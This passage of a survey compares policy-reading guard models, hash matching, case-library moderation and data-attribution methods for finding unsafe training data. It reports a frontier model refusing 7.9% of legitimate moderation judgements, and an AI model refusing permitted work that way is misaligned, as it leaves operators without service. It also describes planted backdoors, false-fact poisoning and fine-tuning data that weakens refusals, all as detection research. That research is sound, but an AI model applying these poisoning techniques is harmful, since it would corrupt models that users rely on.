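ROOST and OpenAI say that gpt-oss-safeguard can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, but early testing suggests that 400 to 600 tokens work best. A policy that is too short leaves out necessary detail, and one that is too long can confuse the model. They also found that each additional policy in the prompt lowers accuracy slightly. An operator with several policies can check them in separate runs, but this costs more. Their guide advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and recommends stating which rule takes priority when two conflict.

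### The competition from general-purpose models

An operator could give the same policy to a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems. Specialised guards come out ahead in several of their developers' own tests, but the reverse is true in *SafePyramid*, a benchmark from ByteDance and the University of Melbourne. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, criticise DynaBench because many of its rules, such as "Never use emojis", have little to do with safety. Their own benchmark pairs 1,000 conversations with policies at three levels of difficulty:

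- about 16 separate rules
- about 29 rules, some of which make exceptions to others or add conditions
- about 33 rules of the same kinds, rewritten with invented concepts that no model can know from training

The model has to name every rule that the conversation breaks and no others. Most of the specialised guards can't produce a list of rules, so Zhang and colleagues also asked about one rule at a time and combined the answers. The table gives the share of cases in which exactly the right set of rules was identified.

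| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard-8B, one rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

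When rules depended on one another, gpt-oss-safeguard almost never got the whole set right. Asking about one rule at a time brought it much closer to GPT-5.5, which suggests that it can apply most single rules but often fails to combine them. This method takes about 29 runs for an average policy at the middle level. It works partly because the researchers had already grouped each rule with the exceptions and conditions that affect it, which someone would have to do for a real policy.

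Exact match is a strict standard. If its errors are independent, a model that gets 54% of the 16-rule policies completely right has judged about 96% of the individual rules correctly. Label errors also lower the highest possible score. Language models assigned the labels, and experts agreed with over 90% of those they checked. If 2% of the remaining labels are wrong, a perfect judge would match only about 72% of the 16-rule policies. The gap between the two models is much too large for label errors to explain, although GPT-5.5 is also newer.

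A frontier model isn't always the better choice. GPT-5.5 refused to judge 7.9% of the cases, while the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model refused 0.5%. Zhang and colleagues left refusals out of the scores. An operator can also run gpt-oss-safeguard or DynaGuard on its own computers, which matters to a hospital or bank that can't send conversations to another company.

### Screening first, and noticing new harms

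Because reasoning takes a lot of compute, operators often use it only in the second stage of a cascade, after a small classifier has screened everything. Small classifiers at OpenAI, for example, pass content about biology or self-harm to Safety Reasoner. Safety Reasoner sometimes runs in the background while the user continues, and the system intervenes if it finds something unsafe.

The screening classifier brings back some of the problems that reading the policy is meant to solve. If it has never learned to recognise advice on cheating in a game, it won't pass the waterfall post to the reasoning model, however well the policy describes it. The operator can send a random sample of unflagged posts for review, which would at least show that the classifier is missing some. The classifier's confidence is a poor guide to what it has missed, since Pham and colleagues found that every public guard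 model they tested had a calibration error above 30 points on at least one set with an unfamiliar format or policy.

People also have to notice a new harm before they can write a rule about it. Hoover and colleagues cite Air Canada, which had to honour refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake. A rule against promising refunds takes one sentence, but somebody has to foresee the problem or learn about it from a customer. Some harms are also easier to recognise than to define, and for these an operator may do better to add examples to a case library, a store of labelled texts for comparison.

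## Detection by comparison with stored examples

A comparison system checks each item against content that people have already judged. Exact matching finds only copies of known items, while looser matching can also find new ones but makes more mistakes.

### Digital fingerprints

In hash matching, a program converts a file into a short code, called a hash or digital fingerprint, and looks for that code in a database of banned material. A cryptographic hash changes completely if one byte of the file changes, so it finds only identical copies. A perceptual hash changes little when someone resizes or recompresses an image. One simple version shrinks the picture to an 8 × 8 grid and records whether each square is lighter or darker than average, which gives 64 ones and zeros. If the code of a new upload differs from a stored code in only three places, the two pictures are probably the same.

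Fingerprints suit material that is banned whatever the context. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, recommends hash matching for intimate images shared without consent (*Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images*, 2026). A match also spares reviewers from looking at the image (Society for Computers & Law, *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*).

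However, a fingerprint can't identify an image that nobody has reported. Ofcom's rules on child sexual abuse material, announced in November 2026, therefore treat known and unknown images separately. According to CNA's *UK regulator orders tougher action on child abuse material*, online services will have to make more use of technology that detects known images, and some will also have to use automated tools to find unknown ones. Text is even harder to fingerprint, because an author can change every word and keep the meaning.

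Investigators can use known items as starting points for a wider search. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) examined LAION-5B, an image dataset partly used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. He combined both types of fingerprint with classifiers and a search for similar images, and found many hundreds of known abuse images, along with new candidates that outside organisations later verified. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that 27 fingerprint matches in one part of the data led to 2,773 search results. Such results still need checking because an image can resemble an illegal one without being illegal.

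### Nearest neighbours and votes

A search for similar content relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or image, so that items alike in meaning lie close together. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are two embeddings, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. For example, the two-number embeddings (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.96, while (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0) have a similarity of 0.8. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

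Suppose the video game forum from the previous section replaces its written policy on cheating with a case library. A player posts that standing behind the waterfall on level 3 gives unlimited gold. The system retrieves the five most similar cases and counts a case's vote only if its similarity to the post reaches the threshold set for that case. The cases and numbers are invented.

| Stored case | Label | Similarity | Threshold | Vote |
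|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Crouch under the bridge on level 5 and the guards walk past" | Violates | 0.91 | 0.85 | Violates |
| "How do I get past the waterfall guards?" | Allowed | 0.88 | 0.90 | None |
| "Drop your gold in the river and it doubles" | Violates | 0.86 | 0.80 | Violates |
| "The waterfall on level 3 looks beautiful" | Allowed | 0.84 | 0.80 | Allowed |
| "I reported someone for hiding behind the waterfall" | Allowed | 0.82 | 0.85 | None |

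The vote is two to one for "violates", so the system flags the post. Without the thresholds, the three allowed cases would have outvoted the other two just because they mention the same waterfall or guards.

If the moderators later decide to permit tricks in the solo campaign, they relabel the bridge and river cases as "allowed". The same post then gets three votes to allow it and none against, without a change to any model. If no case reaches its threshold, the system can treat the post as unfamiliar and send it to a person.

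### Class-RAG

A system can also pass the retrieved cases to a language model instead of counting votes. Meta's Class-RAG (2024) is an early example. Chen and colleagues built a library of 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe prompts by grouping similar training prompts and storing the most central prompt from each group. For each new prompt, Class-RAG retrieves the two nearest safe cases and the two nearest unsafe ones, with a short explanation of each label. A fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters then uses all four to classify the new prompt.

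Class-RAG had an AUPRC of only 0.229 with its original library on I2P++, a set of image prompts from a different source. The same Llama model fine-tuned without retrieval scored 0.165, and a much smaller Meta classifier scored 0.361. Comparison with stored examples therefore helped little with unfamiliar text. Chen and colleagues then added 1,691 examples to the library, which raised the AUPRC to 0.791 without retraining. On another outside set, UD, it rose from 0.917 to 0.985.

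Chen and colleagues took the added examples from the same two datasets as the test prompts, but kept the test prompts themselves out of the library. In I2P++, all the unsafe prompts come from one collection, and all the safe ones are captions from a collection of photographs, so some of the gain could come from recognising the style of each source. The result shows that an operator can quickly fix a failure by adding examples of it to the library, but not how well the system would detect a harm that has no examples there.

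Chen and colleagues also reversed every label in the original library and removed the explanations, to test whether Class-RAG's verdicts would change to match the new labels. Class-RAG changed its verdict to "unsafe" for 99.49% of the safe prompts, but to "safe" for only 12.29% of the unsafe ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training. An operator could therefore use the library to prohibit something new, but would have trouble using it to permit something the model had learned to reject.

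### CaseLaw

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, avoid this problem by leaving the final decision to a vote. They work at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social media company behind RedNote, and tested their system on posts that may set men and women against each other. Moderators had sorted 50,000 posts into four levels, from safe to high risk. The team used 40,000 of these both for training and as the case library, 5,000 to set thresholds, and 5,000 for testing.

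CaseLaw processes a note in four steps:

1. A model called NoteCap extracts six to eight suspicious phrases in their original wording and adds a short summary of the main claim, the topic, the subtopic and the type of expression.
2. An embedding model converts this record into numbers.
3. The system retrieves the 16 nearest cases, and those that reach their own thresholds vote.
4. The level with the most votes wins. If no case qualifies, a person reviews the note.

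Lu and colleagues set each threshold by weighing the violations a case helped catch against the safe notes it wrongly flagged. Cases that only hint at hostility generally got higher thresholds, so they vote only on close matches.

Content-safety experts wrote four exemptions to simulate a policy change. One exempts factual accounts of an individual that do not generalise to men or women as a group. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 notes. The table gives precision and recall averaged over the four levels.

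| System | Precision, old policy | Recall, old policy | Precision, new policy | Recall, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% | 83.9% | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Class-RAG | 79.5% | 78.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% | 76.6% | 65.1% | 65.6% |
| Model given only the policy | 49.8% | 49.8% | 45.9% | 46.1% |

CaseLaw lost less than two points, while Class-RAG and the fine-tuned model each lost more than ten. But Lu and colleagues don't report retraining the fine-tuned model on the new labels, and its score suggests they didn't. A model that kept applying the old rules would be right on about 77% of the notes whose labels had not changed. Those notes are 80% of the total, so it would get about 61% of all notes right, plus a few where an old mistake happened to match the new label. The reported recall is 65.6%. The experiment shows that relabelling a library works, but not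 that it works better than retraining a classifier on the same labels.

Class-RAG's drop is more surprising because its library can also be edited. The exemptions move notes to lower risk levels, and Chen and colleagues had found that Class-RAG resists changes in that direction. That may explain the drop, if Lu and colleagues updated the library.

Relabelling also takes time. If the changes were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the 40,000 library cases needed new labels, which would take 133 hours at a minute each. Moderators would first have to find the affected cases. Lu and colleagues suggest searching by keyword and by similarity to a few examples, but their experiment did not test this search because annotators had already checked every note for exemptions. Any case the search misses keeps its old label and still counts in the vote.

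CaseLaw's decisions are easier to trace than those of most classifiers. A moderator can see which cases were used in the vote, read the stored reason for each label and correct any label that is wrong. The votes determine the verdict, whereas the rules cited by the policy-reading guard LPG did not reliably determine its verdicts. Errors in matching notes are harder to fix, because the votes don't show why the embedding model rated two notes as similar.

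### The cost of a "training-free" system

Lu and colleagues call CaseLaw "training-free", but they trained its extractor, NoteCap, on 100,000 annotated notes. They describe this as a one-time preparation, and NoteCap did stay the same when the policy changed. "Training-free" is therefore a fair description of later updates, but a company building such a system from scratch still needs an extractor.

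A general-purpose model can replace NoteCap as the extractor with some loss of quality. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, precision on safe notes was 80.0% and recall 86.2%, compared with 85.3% and 89.0% for NoteCap. On unsafe notes, the difference was about one to two points. GPT-6.1-sol was also less consistent. Over five runs on the same notes, the five nearest cases changed at least once for 11.6% of the safe notes, while they never changed with NoteCap.

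Searching the library takes almost no computation. If each embedding has 4,096 numbers, comparing a note with all 40,000 cases takes about 330 million arithmetic operations. CaseLaw's embedding model has 8 billion parameters and needs about 16 billion operations for every token it reads. Before the embedding model runs, NoteCap has to write its record, including a summary of roughly 150 to 200 words. A guard model can stop after writing one token, so CaseLaw may well need more computation per note than a guard model of similar size, though it saves work when the rules change.

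Human review adds to the cost, but Lu and colleagues' results don't include the share of notes that CaseLaw sends to reviewers. A system that referred 1% of them would be much cheaper to run than one that referred 10%, even if both had the same precision.

### Similar topic, different harm

Embeddings often represent what a text is about better than whether it is harmful. OpenAI's annotators labelled the call for death to all immigrants differently from the warning against such threats, but the two texts share a subject and several ideas. A search that places them close together will match one of them to a stored example with the wrong label.

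Lu and colleagues measured how much the representation of a note affects detection, using 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe notes and the same embedding model each time. Embedding the original content directly gave precision and recall between 64% and 69%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Embedding a language model's summary raised them to between 72% and 75%, and embedding NoteCap's records raised them to between 85% and 88%. Most of the improvement over guessing depended on the extractor. An operator who puts posts into a standard embedding model and counts the labels of the nearest examples will probably get much weaker results than CaseLaw's.

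Training a better extractor is one remedy. Some data attribution methods instead compare examples using the internal representations of the model whose behaviour they are meant to explain.

### Keeping the library useful

The library has to cover many different cases. CaseLaw's F1, averaged over the four levels, rose from 64.0% with 1,000 cases to 72.3% with 5,000, 78.4% with 20,000 and 83.8% with 40,000. Doubling the library from 20,000 cases still added more than five points, so 40,000 may not be enough to cover even this one subject.

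The mix of cases matters as much as the number. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, F1 fell from 83.8% to 69.3%, and recall for the worst-detected level fell to 51.4%. Cases with a common label fill more of the 16 places and can outvote the rest. Near-duplicates cause a similar problem, since one mislabelled case with ten copies can add eleven wrong votes. F1 fell to 69.5% when three-quarters of the 40,000 cases had near-duplicates in the library, even though the library still held 17,240 distinct groups. That is lower than the score with only 5,000 cases, so the duplicates did more harm than just taking up space.

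Ordinary traffic consists mostly of safe posts and contains many copies of popular ones, so someone has to select the new cases for the library. Lu and colleagues keep recent decisions in a separate store, and moderators check a sample from each batch. A batch can enter the library only if the moderators agree with at least 95% of the sampled labels. Each new case then needs its own threshold.

Systems that monitor AI agents may have too few examples for this approach. *LiSA* (2026) addresses settings where failures are rare and feedback comes from occasional user reports. It leaves the underlying guard unchanged and organises the reports into reusable guidance, so a few reports can affect more than the exact cases they describe.

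### Past decisions or a written policy

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose models either a written policy or about 100 labelled posts, then tested them on 1,000 random posts from Bluesky, a social network. Of these posts, 2.7% were unsafe. The best model, Gemini 3.5, reached an F1 of 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with the examples. Because so few posts were unsafe, that difference amounts to about one extra false alarm.

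Using examples is slower and more expensive than using the full policy, because the model has to process all the example posts and their images with every request. Gemma 4, an open model, ran about 6.5 times slower with examples, and Gemini 3.5 cost 2.7 times as much. CaseLaw avoids this extra processing by comparing stored embeddings, and Class-RAG limits it by retrieving only four short texts.

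The models did best with typical examples of each harm. They did much worse with the examples most similar to the post under review, because they then flagged too many posts, often as rude. A likely cause is that, for each post, the models received ten examples for each harm label but only ten safe examples in total. A harmless joke could therefore be shown with dozens of similar posts labelled harmful. Class-RAG uses equal numbers of safe and unsafe neighbours, which should reduce this effect.

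Past decisions can also be wrong. Majumdar and colleagues took their harmful examples from Bluesky's moderation decisions. When they reviewed 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled, they judged about 16% of them safe. A library built from such decisions without further checks would contain the same errors.

### Separating the summary from the judgement

*Summarize, Judge, Refine* (Ahmed, Qin and Huang, 2026) also separates describing content from judging it, but uses a trained judge instead of a vote. The system, at Meta, looks for misleading advertisements. One model separately summarizes an advertisement and the web page it links to. Another model receives only the summaries and the policy, and judges whether the page matches the advertisement's claims.

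The researchers train the two models in turn. The judge learns from labelled summaries. The summarising model then writes 16 versions of each summary and gets a reward for those that lead the judge to the correct verdict. This teaches it to include details that matter under the policy, such as a price that appears in the advertisement but not on the page.

Working with text also makes it easier to create training examples. It is hard to turn an honest video advertisement into a convincing dishonest one, but a language model can easily rewrite the summary of its web page so that the two no longer match. The table gives F1 for each type of advertisement.

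| System | Legitimate ads | Misleading ads |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no training | 0.641 | 0.918 |
| Summary and judge, no training | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Summary and judge, only the judge trained | 0.742 | 0.925 |
| One model, trained on the full task | 0.753 | 0.929 |
| Summary and judge, three rounds with synthetic examples | 0.793 | 0.937 |
| The same, with no real misleading ads in training | 0.782 | 0.936 |

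Splitting the task in two makes almost no difference without training. The full system does best, but its F1 on legitimate advertisements went from 0.748 after the first round to 0.723 after the second and 0.793 after the third. Given these swings, its three-point lead over the best single-model method (0.762) is not very reliable.

The last row is more useful to an operator with a new rule and no recorded violations. A case library would have no examples to retrieve for that rule, but this system, using only synthetic violations, came within about a point of the full version. It still needed verified legitimate advertisements and a policy clear enough for a model to generate examples that violate it.

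Ahmed and colleagues argue that a policy change would require retraining only the text-based judge. They tested one task on Meta's internal data and did not test a policy change. They also used the same large model for every role, so any saving from a smaller judge remains untested. Each advertisement needs two model runs instead of one.

A policy change could also make the summaries inadequate, because the summarising model learns to report what the current judge needs and may omit details that matter under a new rule. If the policy later required loan advertisements to state the interest rate, a judge could not enforce it from summaries that never mention interest rates. NoteCap could have the same weakness, since it selects the phrases it classifies as risky. In both systems, the operator would have to retrain the model that describes the content, and CaseLaw's operator would also have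 to reprocess the whole library.

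## How data attribution finds unsafe training data

Data attribution starts with something a trained model did, such as writing a phishing email, and estimates how much each training example contributed to it. Moderation classifiers and case libraries instead assess a text by its content. Attribution can therefore give a high score to an example that looks harmless and a low score to a refusal full of dangerous words.

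The most direct method is to retrain the model without one example, check whether it still writes the phishing email, and repeat this for every example. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) rule this out for language models in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* because it requires too much retraining. A fine-tuning set of 50,000 examples would need 50,000 training runs. If each took an hour and a half on one GPU, the total would be 75,000 GPU hours, or about $225,000 at the $3 per hour assumed earlier. The developer could still miss the cause, because if ten near-copies of an example taught the model to write phishing emails, removing any one of them would change little.

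Practical methods therefore train the model once and estimate the effect of each example. Pan and colleagues follow a typical procedure:

1. The developer observes unsafe outputs, in tests or through user reports.
2. These outputs, or a few training examples already known to be unsafe, become the target set.
3. An attribution method scores every training example for its influence on the target set.
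4. The developer removes the K examples with the highest scores.
5. The developer retrains the model on the rest.
6. New tests show whether the unsafe behaviour has become rarer.

The scores only rank the examples, so the developer has to choose K, the number to remove. If a training set contains 100 unsafe examples and K is 500, at least 400 of the removed examples are harmless.

### From gradients to influence

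The gradient for a text is a list of numbers, one for each of the model's parameters, that describes how quickly the loss on that text would change if each parameter increased. Training on an example moves the parameters a small step against its gradient:

change in parameters = −η × g_z

Here g_z is the gradient for the training example z, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Let g_t be the gradient for a target t, such as the phishing email. The step lowers the loss on the phishing email by about

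influence of z on t = η × (g_t · g_z)

The dot product g_t · g_z multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. If it is positive, training on z made the phishing email more probable. The TracIn method is based on this product.

An example with a very long gradient can dominate the ranking, whatever direction the gradient points in. Pan and colleagues therefore use cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of the two gradients:

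influence = η × (g_t · g_z) / (|g_t| × |g_z|)

Here η is the average learning rate. Since it is the same for every example, it doesn't affect the ranking.

Both formulas describe a single training step. Influence functions, which statisticians developed decades before language models, estimate what would happen if z had slightly more weight and training continued until the loss stopped falling:

influence = g_t · (H⁻¹ g_z)

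H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. In directions where the loss curves steeply, a small move reaches the new minimum, so the inverse Hessian reduces the contribution of those directions. For a model with 7 billion parameters, H has about 49 billion billion entries, so methods for language models have to approximate it. Li and colleagues cite several studies that found influence functions fragile and inaccurate on large networks.

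The cheapest alternative doesn't use gradients of the parameters at all. It compares hidden states, the activations that the model computes at a given layer:

similarity = cos(h_z, h_t)

Here h_z and h_t are the hidden states for the training example z and the target t. The calculation is the same as a search in a case library, but it uses the model's own activations instead of a separate embedding. It doesn't estimate how training on z changes the probability of t, so a high score is only indirect evidence that z caused the behaviour.

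### Three examples and two parameters

In this example with invented numbers, a model has only two parameters, and the gradient for a phishing email it wrote is (0.6, 0.8). The training set contains a scam text message, a quiz question with the answer "Paris", and a refusal to write a phishing email. The loss curves four times as steeply along the first parameter as along the second, so the inverse Hessian divides the product of the gradients' first components by 4.

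| Training example | Gradient | Dot product | Cosine | With inverse Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam text message | (0.5, 1.2) | 1.26 | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| "Paris" | (4, −1) | 1.60 | 0.39 | −0.20 |
| Refusal | (−0.8, −0.6) | −0.96 | −0.96 | −0.60 |

For the scam message, the dot product is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 1.26. Its gradient has a length of 1.3 and the target's has a length of 1, so the cosine is 1.26 / 1.3, or 0.97. With the inverse Hessian, the score is 0.6 × 0.5 / 4 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 1.04.

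If K is 1, the dot product removes the quiz answer, while the other two formulas remove the scam message. The quiz answer has a high dot product mainly because its gradient is long. Li and colleagues found that short answers tend to have longer gradients in real models too, because an example's gradient is an average over its tokens.

The refusal has a negative score under all three formulas, so it stays in the training set.

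### Why long answers blur the signal

The toy example treats the phishing email as one unit, but a language model writes it token by token. The gradient for the whole answer is the sum of the gradients for its tokens:

g_t = sum over i = 1 to n of ∇ℓ(r_i | p, r_1 … r_(i−1))

Here p is the prompt, r_i is the i-th token of an answer of n tokens, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on that token, given everything before it. Pan and colleagues report that tokens directly tied to the unsafe content have much stronger gradients than the others. But a long answer can contain so many greetings, stop words and harmless facts that their combined contribution is larger.

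Suppose an answer has 190 neutral tokens, each with a gradient of (1, 0), and 10 unsafe tokens, each with a gradient of (0, 3). The sum is (190, 30). A harmless training example with the gradient (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.99 with this sum, and an unsafe one with the gradient (0, 1) has a cosine of 0.16, so the method would remove the harmless example first. If the sum included only the unsafe tokens, the cosine would be 0 for the harmless example and 1 for the unsafe one. In real models, the gradients of neutral tokens point in many directions and partly cancel, so the effect is less extreme.

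Pan and colleagues have proposed two remedies. The first version of their paper describes a method called DABUF. When outputs are short, as in their tests of gender bias, DABUF uses them directly as the target set. For jailbreaks, where outputs are long, Llama Guard 3 first screens the whole training set of more than 40,000 examples and flags fewer than 200. People then discard the false positives, and the remaining flagged examples become the target set.

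This remedy weakens the case for replacing classifiers with attribution. DABUF runs a guard model on every training example before it computes any gradients, so the screening adds to the computation that attribution requires. Examples of harms outside Llama Guard's categories are also less likely to enter the target set, although a developer could add some from user reports.

The checked examples also contain neutral tokens, but they may work better than raw outputs because adding up the gradients of many different examples partly cancels the neutral parts and strengthens any direction the unsafe parts share.

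The second version, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, presents Denoised Representation Attribution (DRA), which reduces the effect of neutral tokens on the representations of both the targets and the training examples. These representations can be hidden states or gradients. In the example with 200 tokens, reducing the neutral part of the sum from 190 to 10 would raise the cosine with the unsafe example from 0.16 to 0.95. The abstract reports large improvements over other attribution methods on jailbreaks and gender bias.

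*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the individual target texts with a direction in the model's activations, such as one learned by a linear probe for a concept. A direction learned from many texts should depend less on the incidental wording of any one text.

### RepT

Li and colleagues' method, Representation Gradient Tracing (RepT), avoids most of the neutral tokens by looking at only two positions in each example. It takes the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the request. It then takes a gradient at the first token of the answer. This gradient describes how the hidden state, as opposed to the parameters, would have to change to make the answer more probable. RepT joins the two lists into one "signature" and compares signatures:

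influence = cos(signature of z, signature of t)

To choose a layer, the researchers measure how similar each layer's hidden states are to those of the previous layer. They select the layer where similarity is lowest, or the last layer if there is no clear minimum.

They tested RepT on fine-tuning sets in which they had planted bad examples:

- 250 harmful requests with compliant answers among 4,750 ordinary instructions
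- 250 examples with a backdoor among 4,750 ordinary ones, in which the prompt starts with "TY" and the answer contains an insult
- 100 false statements about silver, which give its symbol as Na (sodium) instead of Ag, among 900 ordinary examples

Training on each set worked as intended. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters complied with all the harmful test requests, used the insult in 99.2% of its answers to prompts with the trigger, and repeated the error about silver 81.7% of the time. The table shows what share of the top K ranked examples were planted. K is the total number of planted examples, so precision and recall are equal.

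| Method | Harmful answers (K = 250) | Backdoor (K = 250) | Errors about silver (K = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Influence functions | 10.0% | 5.8% | 34.7% |
| TracIn (dot product) | 13.2% | 6.2% | 36.7% |
| LESS (cosine) | 24.0% | 7.2% | 17.7% |
| RepT | 98.8% | 99.8% | 93.9% |

RepT's lead is very large, but the test with harmful answers is fairly easy. The other examples were general instructions, and the researchers did not add refusals of harmful requests, so a method that only recognised dangerous subjects could have done well. Refusals would make the test harder, because a refusal and a compliant answer to the same request share the first half of the signature, and RepT could tell them apart only by the second half.

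The backdoor test is more impressive because the planted and ordinary examples came from the same collection and covered the same subjects. A moderation classifier might flag the insults, but it would not connect them to the trigger. RepT grouped the planted examples even though nobody had set it to look for "TY". However, the target prompts contained the trigger, so the developer would already have had to come across it.

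It is less certain how far RepT outperforms LESS. At K = 100, the paper reports a precision for LESS of 42.5% in one comparison and 85.1% in another, for what appears to be the same test on Llama 2. RepT scores more than 99% in both.

RepT can also identify individual words. It scales every token's gradient to the same length, then compares the gradient of each token in a suspicious training example with the sum of the gradients for the bad answer. In the silver example, the token "Na" had the highest scores. A developer could then correct one word in a long article and keep the rest.

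Averaging over all the tokens made the ranking worse in Li and colleagues' tests, which fits Pan and colleagues' account of neutral tokens. But because RepT relies on the first token of the answer, someone who plants bad examples could begin each answer with a harmless introduction and put the dangerous content later. RepT would then have to rely mainly on the prompt.

### LARF

*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents LARF, a method for finding harmless-looking examples that weaken a model's refusals. He and colleagues had found such examples in the Alpaca and Dolly collections. LARF uses only hidden states and runs before fine-tuning, so it predicts which examples will do damage instead of tracing the damage afterward.

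The researchers first looked for the layer that most affects refusals. They used an uncensored language model to generate 110 harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding phrases, such as "kill time". Safety-trained models sometimes refuse such prompts. The researchers strengthened or weakened one layer at a time by 10% or 20% and counted the refusals. In Llama 3, layer 13 had the largest effect.

LARF then computes two averages at that layer, r_unsafe for harmful requests with compliant answers and r_safe for the same requests with refusals. A training example with the hidden state r gets the score

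score = cos(r, r_unsafe) − cos(r, r_safe)

Both reference sets contain the same requests, so an example that merely shares their subject is similar to both averages. Subtracting the second term cancels most of that similarity. When LARF used only the first term, the examples it selected did less damage to the model.

To test the ranking, the researchers fine-tuned models on the 1,000 examples that each method ranked as most damaging. The next table gives the share of harmful HarmBench requests that the fine-tuned models complied with. Bi-Anchoring is He and colleagues' gradient method. GradSafe uses only the prompt and computes the gradient for the fixed answer "Sure". SEAL trains a separate model to rank the examples. The GPU hours are for ranking Alpaca with Llama 3.1.

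| Method | GPU hours | Llama 3, Alpaca | Llama 3.1, Alpaca | Llama 3, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | – | 15.0% | 18.5% | 39.3% |
| LARF | 0.5 | 35.5% | 39.0% | 78.5% |
| Bi-Anchoring | 12 | 35.0% | 12.5% | 75.0% |
| GradSafe | 5.3 | 16.0% | 5.0% | 82.0% |
| SEAL | 48 | 13.5% | 13.0% | 13.0% |

LARF needs the least compute and is the only method that does much better than random selection in all three columns. GradSafe has a higher compliance rate on Llama 3 and Dolly, although the paper says that LARF has the highest rate for every model and dataset. Llama 3.1 complied with 3.5% of the HarmBench requests before fine-tuning and with none after training on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that LARF ranked safest.

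Length may explain part of the effect. For Llama 3.1, 872 of the 1,000 most damaging Alpaca examples were point-by-point answers, compared with about 276 in an average 1,000, and they were two and a half times as long. The random examples had answers of ordinary length, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the effect comes from long lists and how much from anything else LARF detects.

LARF also relies on a taxonomy. Its reference set has five requests from each of 20 harm categories, which largely match the categories in the safety tests. The researchers acknowledge that the results depend on the choice of reference set. To cover a different kind of harm, a developer would have to write new reference examples, but 100 requests with two answers each are far fewer examples than a classifier usually needs.

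### Whether removing the examples helps

Training a model on the worst 1,000 examples exaggerates their effect. Developers need to know what happens when they remove such examples and train on the rest. The LARF paper tests this with sets of 10,000 examples about code, medicine and mathematics, removing either the 2,000 with the highest scores or, for comparison, 2,000 at random.

Removing training data with LARF lowered compliance with harmful requests by less than 3 percentage points on average across nine combinations of model and dataset, and by 6 at most. Compliance fell from 28% to 22% for Llama 3 trained on code, but stayed at 14.5% for Llama 3.1 trained on mathematics. Performance on the intended tasks hardly changed. The safety gain is modest for discarding a fifth of the data, and the paper says that filtering alone cannot fully prevent the loss of safety.

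Rosser and Lee had less success in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They used many standard attribution methods to find the examples behind a given behaviour in OLMo's fine-tuning data, then removed those examples. This changed most of the behaviours little. The behaviours tested included bold formatting, presenting both sides of an argument, a liberal lean, and telling users that their feelings are valid.

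Goodfire had more success with OLMo 2, where removing flagged examples reduced a harmful behaviour by 63%. This behaviour also arose naturally, but at a different stage of training, direct preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Goodfire could tell this because OLMo's developers had published the model from before and after that stage. Goodfire ranked the pairs, then either removed the top 30,000 or swapped their "accepted" and "rejected" labels, and repeated the stage.

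The planted examples in RepT's tests were few and similar, so removing them would probably remove most of the cause. A habit such as bold formatting may come from a large part of the training data, or from pretraining, so removing the top few thousand examples would leave many others that teach it. Li and colleagues say that RepT's usefulness for such diffuse effects needs further research, and the same is true of attribution in general. Even a correct ranking of the contributing examples may not give the developer a practical way to remove the behaviour.

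### What attribution costs

Computing gradients takes nearly all the computation in training, so computing them for a whole training set takes about as much computation as one training pass. Hidden states only require running the model, which takes a third as much. For 50,000 examples of 1,000 tokens and a model with 8 billion parameters, gradients take about an hour and a half of GPU time and hidden states take about half an hour. LARF can stop after the layer it uses, so on Llama 3 it needs about a seventh of the computation of a training pass.

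Storage can be a bigger problem than computation. In tests by Li, Zhao and colleagues, one gradient for all the parameters of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 took 25.1 gigabytes, so gradients for 5,000 examples would need about 125 terabytes. LESS uses random projection, which combines each gradient's numbers at random into a much shorter list while roughly preserving the angles between gradients. If the list has 8,192 numbers, each example takes 32 kilobytes. DABUF uses the same technique.

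However, projecting a gradient can take more computing than calculating it. If every number in the gradient contributes to every number in the shorter list, projecting one gradient for this model takes about 110 trillion operations, while calculating that gradient for a text of 200 tokens takes about 8 trillion. This may be why LESS is slow when it uses all the parameters. The table gives running times for the test with harmful answers, in hours on an H100 GPU.

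| Method | 7 billion parameters, LoRA | 7 billion, all parameters | 70 billion, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 20.1 | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| LESS | 0.56 | 140 | 4.76 |
| RepT | 0.37 | 0.43 | 4.97 |

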